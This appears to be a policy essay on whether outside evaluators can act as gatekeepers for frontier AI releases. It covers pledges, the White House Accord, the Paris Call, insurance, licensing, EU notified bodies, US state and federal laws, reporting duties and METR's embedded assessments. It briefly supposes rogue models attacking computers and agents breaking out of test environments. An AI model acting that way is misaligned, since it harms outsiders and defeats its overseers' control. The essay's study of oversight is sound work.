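Public pledges can make a missing evaluation easier to notice. If every leading developer has promised to work with outside evaluators, a customer or journalist can ask a developer without a report why it has none. Pledges could also increase the share of safe models that evaluators endorse, which in the example above lowers the price of models without an endorsement.

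In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, a promise SE Gyges criticized. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but neither response committed his company to anything.

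Breaking the promise would mainly damage Anthropic's reputation. It might also have legal consequences, because investors can sue a public company for giving them a false account of its safety checks. A company that openly changed its policy would be harder to sue.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

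Under these terms the evaluator judges a company's controls, not whether a particular model is fit for release. A developer could therefore honor the Accord while releasing a model that no evaluator had endorsed, though having no evaluator at all would be more conspicuous. The board committee may be the most useful part for an evaluator, because the evaluator's findings would reach directors who do not run the project.

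The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but the Accord itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

People who sell audits have criticized the Accord for leaving auditors unregulated. Desai (2026), who heads a cybersecurity assessment firm, calls this a giant loophole in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both would profit from high standards, but their point fits signaling theory. If any firm can call itself an independent evaluator, customers learn little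 when a developer hires one.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on November 9. The developers that signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They could also keep to "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could refuse access by saying that it was not appropriate in that case. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This promise may matter more, because if they build the repository, anyone will be able to see which models have no entry.

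Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state or government, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Canadian government's list had six countries, four civil-society organizations and ten companies, the additional one being the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report, which may explain the differences. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia appear on neither list, so only two of the Accord's six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed in Paris.

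The Paris Call sets no sanction for a breach. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. The complaint is fair if the aim is to compel developers. But a report works as a signal without compulsion if people notice when a developer has none and care enough to act on it.

### When the danger falls on outsiders

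Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that customers will care enough about safety. He argues that customers press for it when they bear the risk, but that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither make nor use the model. A rogue model might attack an unrelated company's computers and leave its own user unharmed.

In the earlier example, customers paid only $20 for a dangerous model because they expected to suffer all $80 of the harm. Suppose they suffer five percent of it, or $4, and outsiders suffer the rest. Customers will then pay $96 for a model they know to be dangerous. The developer's costs are $30, so it makes a $66 profit even if evaluators endorse every safe model and customers fully believe their reports. For the release to lose money, customers would have to bear more than 87 percent of the harm.

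The success of SOC 2 reports is consistent with Weil's argument, since a company that asks for one is usually protecting its own data. The history of UL, the product-testing laboratory whose mark appears on billions of products, is also consistent with it. Supporters of private AI certification cite UL because people trust its test results even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that UL's model works because the people who buy a product such as a toaster are usually the ones it could injure.

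Weil also points out that UL started in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers rather than paid by manufacturers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers paid when buildings burned down, so they wanted honest tests. He says UL earned its authority during the decades when it answered to the insurers.

His account of UL today slightly overstates the role of consumers. The US government recognizes UL as one of the laboratories that can test products for workplace safety, so some of the demand for its mark comes from regulation. This strengthens his main argument, because it gives another reason to doubt that customers alone would keep an AI evaluator strict.

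The objection is weaker against some of the other pressures on developers. Injured outsiders can sue, which gives a developer and its investors a reason to care about them, up to the value of the company. Researchers choosing an employer may care about outsiders too. But customers provide a developer's revenue, and they have the least reason to object when others are harmed.

### Whether insurers could supply the missing pressure

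As a remedy, Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm to outsiders, so it would want to know how likely that harm was. In the example, customers pay $96 for the dangerous model, but an insurer that estimates the risk accurately charges $76 to cover the harm to outsiders. The developer is left with $20, less than its costs, just as if customers had borne all the harm themselves.

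The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator. Either way, the evaluator would answer to a company that loses money when the assessment is wrong, and the developer could no longer dismiss it for being strict. Weil compares this with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. Because insurers pay when a driver injures somebody, the institute rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, even though this feature mostly benefits people other than the buyer.

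An evaluator in this position would have influence without a veto. Suppose it finds a weakness that raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from one percent to three. The insurer's expected payment rises from $20 million to $60 million, and the premium rises by at least that $40 million difference. A developer that could fix the weakness for $30 million would save money within a year. The insurer could also make the repair a condition of cover. Weil proposes one-year policies that require a new assessment after a large change, such as a new frontier training run.

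Insurers might still misjudge the price, because they have little experience of serious AI accidents. Weil answers that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had loss records, and that they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess. Competition makes pricing the risk correctly harder than he allows. If three insurers put the yearly chance of the $2 billion claim at one, two and three percent, the developer will probably buy from the one with the lowest estimate. If the true figure is two percent, that insurer undercharges by $20 million a year and may not discover its mistake for decades. It eventually pays for the mistake, which a lenient auditor may never do, but a model could cause great harm in the meantime.

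The larger problem is a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a developer had $10 billion of cover and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster on that scale, the expected harm would be $16 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment would be $10 million. The premium would be the same if the disaster were twice as bad. Weil accepts that at this extreme an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. A $10 billion policy would also be much smaller than Anthropic's own cash, so although it would give another party a reason to check the company's models, it would add little to what the company already stands to lose.

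He proposes several supplements. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. All frontier developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each would then have a financial reason to want strict evaluators inside its competitors.

Weil also argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as preventing model theft and monitoring AI agents, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. This is convincing for agents that break out of a test environment, because small escapes cause small losses that an insurer will pay to avoid. The argument is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A safeguard against that misuse may prevent no ordinary claims, so an insurer with a $10 billion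 limit would have little reason to reward it.

Developers also have little reason to buy such cover voluntarily, because without insurance the victims bear any loss beyond the company's assets. Weil's insurers would therefore influence a release only if a legislature required developers to buy their cover.

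## The view that law must give evaluators a power to block or a duty to report

On this view, lawmakers can create the conditions that Kraakman described. A legislature that can make developers buy insurance can also make them obtain an evaluator's approval. American auditors gained much of their power in the 1930s, when Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to file certified accounts, and Congress could give evaluators of AI models similar power. It could also take the smaller step of requiring an evaluator that suspects a danger to tell an authority, which would then decide whether to stop the release.

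### Licensing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI and require developers to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers the system would regulate.

Under their plan, a government first sets a goal. The goal might be a number, such as the highest rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a license, a private regulator must show that its methods can achieve the goal. It then writes technical rules for its clients, monitors them and penalizes violations. It may also build its own tools, such as software that regularly samples a bank's transactions. The government audits the private regulators and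 can revoke their licenses.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures cannot write technical rules for AI quickly enough, and that the engineers who write industry standards have no democratic mandate for the political choices in them. They contrast AI with riverboat steam boilers, for which the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards in 1836. Those standards needed no vote because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. A standard on bias in AI, however, involves disputes about discrimination that legislatures and courts normally settle. Catastrophic risk from frontier models lies in between, because everyone wants to avoid a pandemic but people disagree about how much risk of one is worth taking for a more useful model.

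The plan would make it illegal to bypass private regulators, because every developer would have to hire one. A developer could still replace a strict regulator, but only with another that met the government's minimum standard. In an earlier version of the plan, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark explain that private regulators should not compete on how far they achieve the public goals. The government therefore needs enough expertise to judge their results, and private regulators must believe they will lose their licenses if they perform badly.

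A government can judge private regulators by their results when the harm is bank fraud, which happens every day, but not when it is a rare catastrophe. Suppose each developer has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe under a strict regulator and a 1 percent chance under a lenient one. If each regulator oversees five developers for ten years, the strict one has a 95 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the lenient one has a 61 percent chance. The government would more likely than not see two clean records. To tell the regulators apart, it would have to compare their methods or count near misses, but it hired private regulators because it lacked the expertise to do this.

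Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. *The New Gatekeepers* describes an enforcer that is harder to dismiss, a large company on which the wrongdoer depends. American regulators require BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms and have ordered American Express to monitor debt collectors and call centers. A debt collector that breaks the rules could lose a vital customer. A law could similarly forbid cloud companies to run frontier models that no licensed evaluator had approved. Approval would then matter even to a developer willing to pay a fine. But the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop models or invest in companies that do.

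### A certifier with the power to block

The EU already relies on accredited private certifiers, called notified bodies, for many products. Langenbucher explains that public authorities keep monitoring them after accreditation. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the developers they assess and of those developers' competitors. They may not help design the systems they assess or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgment.

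A manufacturer cannot legally sell breast implants in the EU without a notified body's certificate. The scandal over the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) therefore shows how a certifier can fail even when it has the power to block. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland as its notified body under a private contract, and the certificate allowed PIP to put the CE marking on its implants, declaring that they met EU requirements. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had used industrial silicone in its implants.

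TÜV Rheinland could have stopped the sales years earlier by withdrawing its certificate, but it had not discovered the fraud. If the patients were right that PIP's own invoices would have exposed the fraud, TÜV Rheinland could have detected it at little expense. However, it had no clear duty to look for fraud.

The EU's Court of Justice considered that duty in February 2017, after a German patient named Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked for guidance. The EU court held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or review the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court accepted that the rules on notified bodies existed to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide when a patient could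 claim damages. National law could not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later, because TÜV Rheinland had done what the rules required. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court disagreed in 2015, but France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018, and French courts have since held the company negligent.

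The two countries' tort laws help explain the difference. German law generally requires that the defendant violated one of a list of protected rights or a rule meant to protect the victim. Once the EU court had ruled out a general duty to inspect, Schmitt had little basis for a claim. French law makes people broadly liable for harm caused by their fault, so a French judge can ask whether a careful certifier would have looked further. The difference may be smaller than the PIP judgments suggest, because the German court later accepted that injured outsiders can sue a notified body in some circumstances.

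In response to the scandal, the EU adopted rules in 2013 and 2017 that require notified bodies to make unannounced visits. A notified body that skips them now breaks a specific rule, which makes negligence easier to prove in either country. A law on frontier models could avoid the same uncertainty by specifying what an evaluator has to check. If it required only an approval, courts would have to work out the evaluator's duties after an accident, and because a model released worldwide could injure people in many countries, those courts could reach different answers.

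### Accreditation in place of strict liability

Langenbucher concludes from the PIP case that liability depends heavily on legal detail and on each country's legal culture. She would rather accredit AI gatekeepers in advance to control their quality than make them strictly liable afterwards.

One of her reasons is that AI laws are new and vague. Auditors work with settled terms such as "going concern" (a company able to stay in business), while experts still disagree about what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable". Under strict liability, a court does not have to ask whether the evaluator was careful, but it must still decide whether the developer did anything wrong. As long as that decision is hard to predict, lawsuits will be expensive and insurers will charge more. Cautious gatekeepers may also protect themselves by demanding precautions that the law does not require.

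She also expects the public to read too much into a certificate. An evaluator may have checked a system only for bias, but customers may take its approval to mean the whole product is safe. Strict liability could then make the evaluator pay for dangers nobody asked it to examine.

Langenbucher's alternative combines accreditation with publication. AI gatekeepers would have to meet independence requirements like those for notified bodies, and they could speak to a committee of the developer's board without interference from management. They would publish their general methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each system they assess. Outsiders could then judge how much weight to give a certificate, and gatekeepers could learn from one another. Langenbucher accepts that this would reduce the commercial value of a gatekeeper's methods and might fix standards too early.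 A frontier developer could also train a model to pass a published test, so evaluators would need to keep the actual tasks secret.

Langenbucher's case against strict liability is convincing while standards remain so unsettled. But TÜV Rheinland was an accredited certifier and still did not look at the invoices. A negligence rule tied to specific duties, such as unannounced checks, would address that failure and avoid most of her objections. Accreditation also gives an evaluator no power to block a release unless the law requires the evaluator's approval. She leaves open whether the EU should require notified bodies for more kinds of AI system.

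### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act itself does not require an outside evaluator. Notified bodies get their role from the separate rules for high-risk systems. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

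Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if they search early and fail to find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, who has no veto.

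The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer cannot dismiss an expert the Commission appointed. But the Commission decides whether to act on the findings, and a developer does not need its approval to release a model.

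California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to monitor developers and review incident reports, but it does not require outside audits either.

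Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes these developers hire an independent auditor every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published standards. A developer with weak standards could therefore pass by following them.

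The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum is about 0.002 percent of the cash Anthropic reported in October.

Other states have considered making certification useful to developers without requiring it. Weil reports that Connecticut's new AI law allows a state department to approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also weakened the direct liability that gatekeepers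 are supposed to supplement.

The most ambitious proposal is a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator (an "independent verification organization" in the bill's terms) to assess its safety practices at least every six months. The assessments would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

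The developer would choose from the licensed evaluators and would have to give the one it chose access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. Every assessment would go to the Department of Commerce at the same time as to the developer. If officials doubted an evaluator's findings, they could order another assessment. A developer would then gain less from choosing a lenient evaluator, provided that officials could tell when to doubt the findings.

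The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is difficult to apply because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not measure the good the model might do in medicine.

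Even this bill would not let the evaluator block a release. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Rep. Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day, and willful disobedience would be a crime.

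| Law or proposal | Does it require outside testing? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | No, but the Commission can order an evaluation | The Commission, if it orders one | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for those that sign, with exceptions | The developer | The Commission, under the Act |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
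| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | An annual audit of compliance, not a test of each model | The developer | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer, from a licensed list | The Secretary of Commerce |

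The bill would also bar states from imposing requirements for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill, a single federal system would replace the Illinois audits, so the quality of outside assessment would depend much more on how strictly the Department of Commerce licensed evaluators.

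### A duty to report suspicions

The 72-hour rule resembles older proposals. In 2016 Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, and Colby Mangels proposed in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* that gatekeepers such as accountants and investment banks should report suspected wrongdoing by their clients to a regulator. According to Andrew Tuch's assessment for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a gatekeeper would fulfill this duty simply by reporting its suspicion. Existing gatekeeper liability would remain in force, but a gatekeeper that reported and continued to act in good faith would gain immunity from lawsuits arising from the information.

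Gadinis and Mangels took their model from money laundering law. An American bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a confidential report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days. It may not tell the customer, and the customer cannot sue it for reporting. The bank does not have to prove a crime. Investigators can combine its report with those of other banks, which may each have seen only one transfer in a larger scheme.

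Tuch sees three advantages in this approach. Gatekeepers liable only for what they know may avoid asking questions, but they would find it harder to avoid becoming suspicious. They also tend to become suspicious early, before they have invested so much in a client that they are tempted to ignore problems. And a regulator that receives their reports can use expertise that a single gatekeeper lacks. This last advantage could matter for AI, because one evaluator may specialize in biological weapons and another in deception. Tuch would extend the proposal to encourage gatekeepers on the same transaction to collaborate, since they may suspect nothing until they combine what they know.

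The bill's duty to refer begins later than the one Gadinis and Mangels proposed. An evaluator must first determine that a risk is both catastrophic and imminent, so an evaluator that wants to avoid trouble with its client can keep testing without reaching that conclusion. A duty based on suspicion would be harder to evade, but it could produce many unnecessary reports. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, many presumably to protect themselves. But frontier testing involves only a few developers and evaluators, so an authority could read every report even if most proved mistaken.

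Tuch's main concern is the immunity. In his example, an underwriter (an investment bank that sells a company's new shares) suspects fraud and reports it. Under a narrow immunity, the underwriter would still have to investigate the company thoroughly to avoid liability to investors. The report would show that it had noticed a warning sign, so a court might expect a more searching investigation. Under a broad immunity, reporting would protect the underwriter from liability to those investors, so it would have less reason to continue investigating.

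An AI evaluator could face the same dilemma. Suppose it suspects a danger that would normally call for $200,000 of further tests. With narrow immunity, a court that saw its report might expect $1 million of tests, so reporting would cost the evaluator an extra $800,000. It might prefer to leave the suspicion out of its files. With broad immunity, it could report the suspicion, skip the further tests and owe nothing if the danger proved real.

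The dilemma is less serious while evaluators face little liability. An evaluator that reports a client probably has more to fear from the client, which could sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement or refuse to work with it again. A law could protect the evaluator from such lawsuits without excusing careless tests. Tuch's problem would return if a legislature also made evaluators liable to people injured by an approved model.

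The FRONTIER Act would grant immunity even broader than the kind that worries Tuch. If a catastrophe occurred, nobody could sue a licensed evaluator that had assessed the model, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. The victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. An evaluator that negligently missed an obvious danger would not be liable, whether or not it had reported anything.

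The bill relies on the evaluator's license instead. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke it if models that the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The evaluator could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This defense gives the evaluator a reason to continue testing after a report, which broad immunity alone would not. The threat of losing its license may also deter a small nonprofit more than the threat of damages, which it could not pay after a catastrophe. However, an official has to notice the failure, and may hesitate to revoke a license if few other evaluators are qualified.

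### Incentives to block and to report

Huang shows that the same change in law enforcement can affect blocking and reporting gatekeepers differently. Suppose the government fines money launderers $100 million and catches one in ten. It then doubles the fine and halves its spending on detection, so it catches one in twenty. A launderer's expected fine remains $10 million. But if a bank pays $1 million whenever the government catches a launderer it has served, the bank's expected liability for each launderer falls from $100,000 to $50,000.

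A bank that can only refuse customers now has less reason to look for launderers. Its refusals hurt launderers no more than before, because being refused doesn't expose them to the larger fine. The larger fine does make a bank's reports more damaging. If half of its reports lead to a conviction, the expected fine for a launderer it reports rises from $50 million to $100 million. Launderers will be keener to avoid a bank known for reporting, so its efforts protect it better, but it also faces less liability. Huang concludes that the overall effect on reporting gatekeepers is uncertain, while the effect on blocking gatekeepers is clearly negative.

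For AI, this favors reporting if a government can impose severe penalties but has few experts to detect violations. The advantage disappears if the law doesn't let officials act on a report. For example, if an evaluator told the California authorities that a developer was about to release a dangerous model, SB 53 would not allow them to stop the release.

Reporting also changes the effect of having several evaluators. When a release requires only one approval, a developer benefits from being able to try many evaluators. Under a reporting duty, one report may be enough to alert the authority, so each additional evaluator that tests the model increases the developer's risk. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 50 percent chance of noticing a danger and then always refuses or reports. Suppose also that the authority acts in time on half of the dangers reported to it:

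| Evaluators that test the model | Chance that refusals stop the release | Chance that reports stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Blocking works better with one evaluator and reporting with several. But a developer that knew about the reporting duty would try to invite only one evaluator, preferably a lenient one. A law could combine the two by requiring developers to get an approval and evaluators to report every serious danger. If one evaluator refused approval and the developer went to a second, the first would already have alerted the authority.

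Under a reporting duty, AI evaluators no longer need to be able to prevent the wrong regardless of the developer's alternatives, which is the condition on Kraakman's list that they find hardest to meet. An evaluator can send a report even if the developer does not need its approval and has already hired another evaluator. In Kraakman's terms, it then acts as a whistleblower rather than a gatekeeper, and the power to disrupt the release moves to the authority. The authority must be able and willing to use that power quickly enough to matter.

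The remaining conditions still apply. Penalties on the developer must be too weak on their own, since otherwise the reports would add cost for little benefit. Evaluators must need legal pressure to report, and many probably would, because an evaluator that reports one developer may lose access to others. A legal duty lets it tell clients that it had no choice. Detecting misconduct must also remain affordable. A duty to report suspicions lowers the cost somewhat, because the evaluator can pass on incomplete evidence for the authority to investigate, but it still has to see enough of the model to become suspicious.

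Developers control outside evaluators' access to their models wherever testing is voluntary. A reporting duty without compulsory testing would make it riskier for developers to invite outside evaluators, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to invite any.

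## Whether an evaluator can stop or delay a release

Whether evaluators can act as gatekeepers depends first on what they can do when a developer is about to release a model they consider dangerous. An evaluator could have any of four powers. It could refuse to test the model or stop testing it. It could publish its findings. It could delay the release, perhaps until a test is repeated. Or it could veto the release.

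Refusing to test comes closest to what Kraakman meant by withholding cooperation. Private evaluators can already refuse, since no law obliges them to work for a developer, but the developer can release the model without them. Losing cooperation hurts the evaluator more, because it cannot test an unreleased model on the developer's own servers without permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission because anyone could download them.

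In the main arrangements between developers and private evaluators, the developer alone decides whether and when to release a model. The terms that have changed over the past year concern publication.

### Who controls publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester may use its results for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes any model OpenAI has not released to the public, that model's outputs, and any work the tester created with it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

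These terms are most restrictive just before a release, when a warning would be most useful. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The tester can tell OpenAI but needs its approval to tell the public. One of the excerpts lifts the confidentiality duty for test results once OpenAI has made the tested version generally available, but by then publishing them can no longer prevent the release. The same excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in less than a year.

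The contracts' terms are also confidential, so a tester that resigned in protest might be unable to explain what it objected to. Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, though they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A legal duty to report suspected dangers would therefore override the need for OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI might be able to contest the report before an official read it.

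When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the post. METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written-out reasoning, and had no right to approve the industry-wide report. A veto by one company would also have stopped METR from publishing the report's findings about its competitors, which may have made the companies more willing to give up approval.

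In October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive access close to an employee's and would publish its results. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could no longer veto their conclusions. METR stated in a review dated October 20 that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, presumably because the two had agreed on its terms earlier.

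Anthropic can still require redactions, which Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) describes as limited exceptions for sensitive information. How limited they are in practice matters a great deal, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is secret to some degree.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two organizations that specialize in tools for examining what happens inside AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay its report. OpenAI still decides when to release the model.

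| Arrangement | Can the developer block the report? | What else can the developer do? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing contracts, 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Ask for changes before approving it |
| METR's joint exercise, early 2026 | Not the industry-wide report | Redact some information |
| METR at Anthropic, before the October terms | Yes | Ask for changes before allowing it |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | No | Require some redactions |
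| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | No | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

METR had the right at Anthropic to disclose redactions and say whether they affected its findings. Its policy includes the same right for projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. This prevents a developer from passing off a heavily redacted report as complete. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

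### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It shows what an evaluator can disclose when it has unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran from mid-August to the end of October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. METR interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, which it used mostly to analyze data.

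METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

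Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version, but METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR explained that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and the public cannot check.

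Anthropic's right in this case to redact any non-public information seems broader than the limited exceptions reported in October. The project began two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so it is not a clean test of them, but it does show that even heavy redaction can leave a conclusion intact.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in public. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative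 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that could veto publication would have had an obvious reason to suppress that second judgment.

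The main finding reached American readers the same day through an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The assessment is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions. It doesn't show whether such conclusions can delay a model's release, because METR was assessing the pace of Anthropic's research and no particular release depended on the result.

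### How a right to publish could delay a release

An evaluator that cannot force a developer to delay a release may still make delay the cheaper choice if it is free to publish its findings. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw shortly before a launch. Fixing the flaw would take a month and cost the developer $30 million in lost sales, while launching under a public warning would cost $100 million. If the developer can veto publication and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a leak, it expects to lose $10 million by launching on time. Without the veto, it expects to lose $100 million, so it waits.

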